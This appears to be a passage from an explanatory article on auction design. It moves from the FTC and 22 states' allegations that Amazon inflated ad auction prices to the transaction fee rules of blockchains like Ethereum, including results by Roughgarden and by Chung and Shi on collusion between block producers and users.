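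Newsroom America's *FTC and 22 States Reveal Unredacted Details in Amazon Ads Auction-Rigging Case* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs filed a less redacted version of the complaint in November 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*, the new details include an allegation that Amazon secretly raised prices by as much as 250 per cent to bring in another $87 million worldwide. The case is pending in a federal court in Washington state. The FTC wants a permanent injunction, and the states are also seeking refunds and civil penalties.

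There is a precedent for requiring disclosure. In September 2025 a federal court ordered Google to make public any material changes to its advertising auctions, after finding that it had raised prices in steps small enough to look like ordinary fluctuations. Itemised charges would go further by letting advertisers check the rule themselves.

### When the operator can collude with a user

Blockchains face a harder version of this problem because the operator changes every few seconds and may be anyone. Users of a network such as Ethereum bid for limited space in the next block of transactions. Whoever produces the block sees the bids, decides which transactions to include, and can add their own.

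Suppose a block takes two transactions, and both pay the third-highest bid, which the block also records. If the bids are 10, 8 and 3, the producer earns 6. The producer could earn 15.98 by inserting a fake bid of 7.99. Even if a rule excluded fake bids, the producer could still pay the third bidder to raise their bid. A fee rule therefore has to discourage cheating by a user alone, by the producer alone, and by the two together.

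Ethereum used a first-price rule until August 2021, and users had to guess how far below their true value to bid. Since then, the network has set a *base fee*, which rises by up to 12.5 per cent after a full block and falls after an empty one. Users pay it plus a tip, which goes to the block's producer. When the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee, a user only has to decide whether the transaction is worth that much and add a small tip.

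The network destroys the base fee instead of giving it to the producer. Suppose the base fee is 5 and Ben's transaction is worth 3 to him. If the producer kept the fee, Ben could pay 5 and privately get 3 back. The producer would earn 2 for space that might otherwise stay empty, and the base fee would no longer set a minimum price. Because the network destroys the 5, Ben and the producer would together lose 2 on such a deal.

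The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden proved that this rule withstands cheating by the producer, alone or together with users. It is also strategy-proof for users, except when more people are willing to pay the base fee than the block can hold, such as during a sudden rush. Users then compete through their tips, which makes it a first-price auction again.

Hao Chung and Elaine Shi then proved that no rule can remove the exception. If blocks have limited room, no fee rule that ever does anything useful is both strategy-proof for users and safe from a deal between the producer and a single user. The proof starts by showing that the producer's income must always be zero. Under a strategy-proof rule, a user who exaggerates very slightly loses almost nothing. If the exaggeration raised the producer's income by more than the user's loss, the two would gain by agreeing on it. So the income can't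 depend on anyone's bid, and it is zero when everybody bids zero.

A block producer who earns nothing under the rules doesn't care whose transaction goes in. If Ana and Ben both want the last place in a block and the rules give it to Ana, Ben can pay the producer to leave her out. Akbarpour and Li only had to keep the auctioneer from lying to bidders, but a block producer can take money from one bidder to change the outcome.

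Such deals are now routine on Ethereum. Since September 2022, specialist companies have assembled most of its blocks. Traders pay them privately for favourable positions in a block, such as just ahead of a large purchase that will move a price, and the companies pass on much of the money to the producers who use their blocks. The base fee can't prevent this, because the traders pay it like everyone else and bargain separately over their position.
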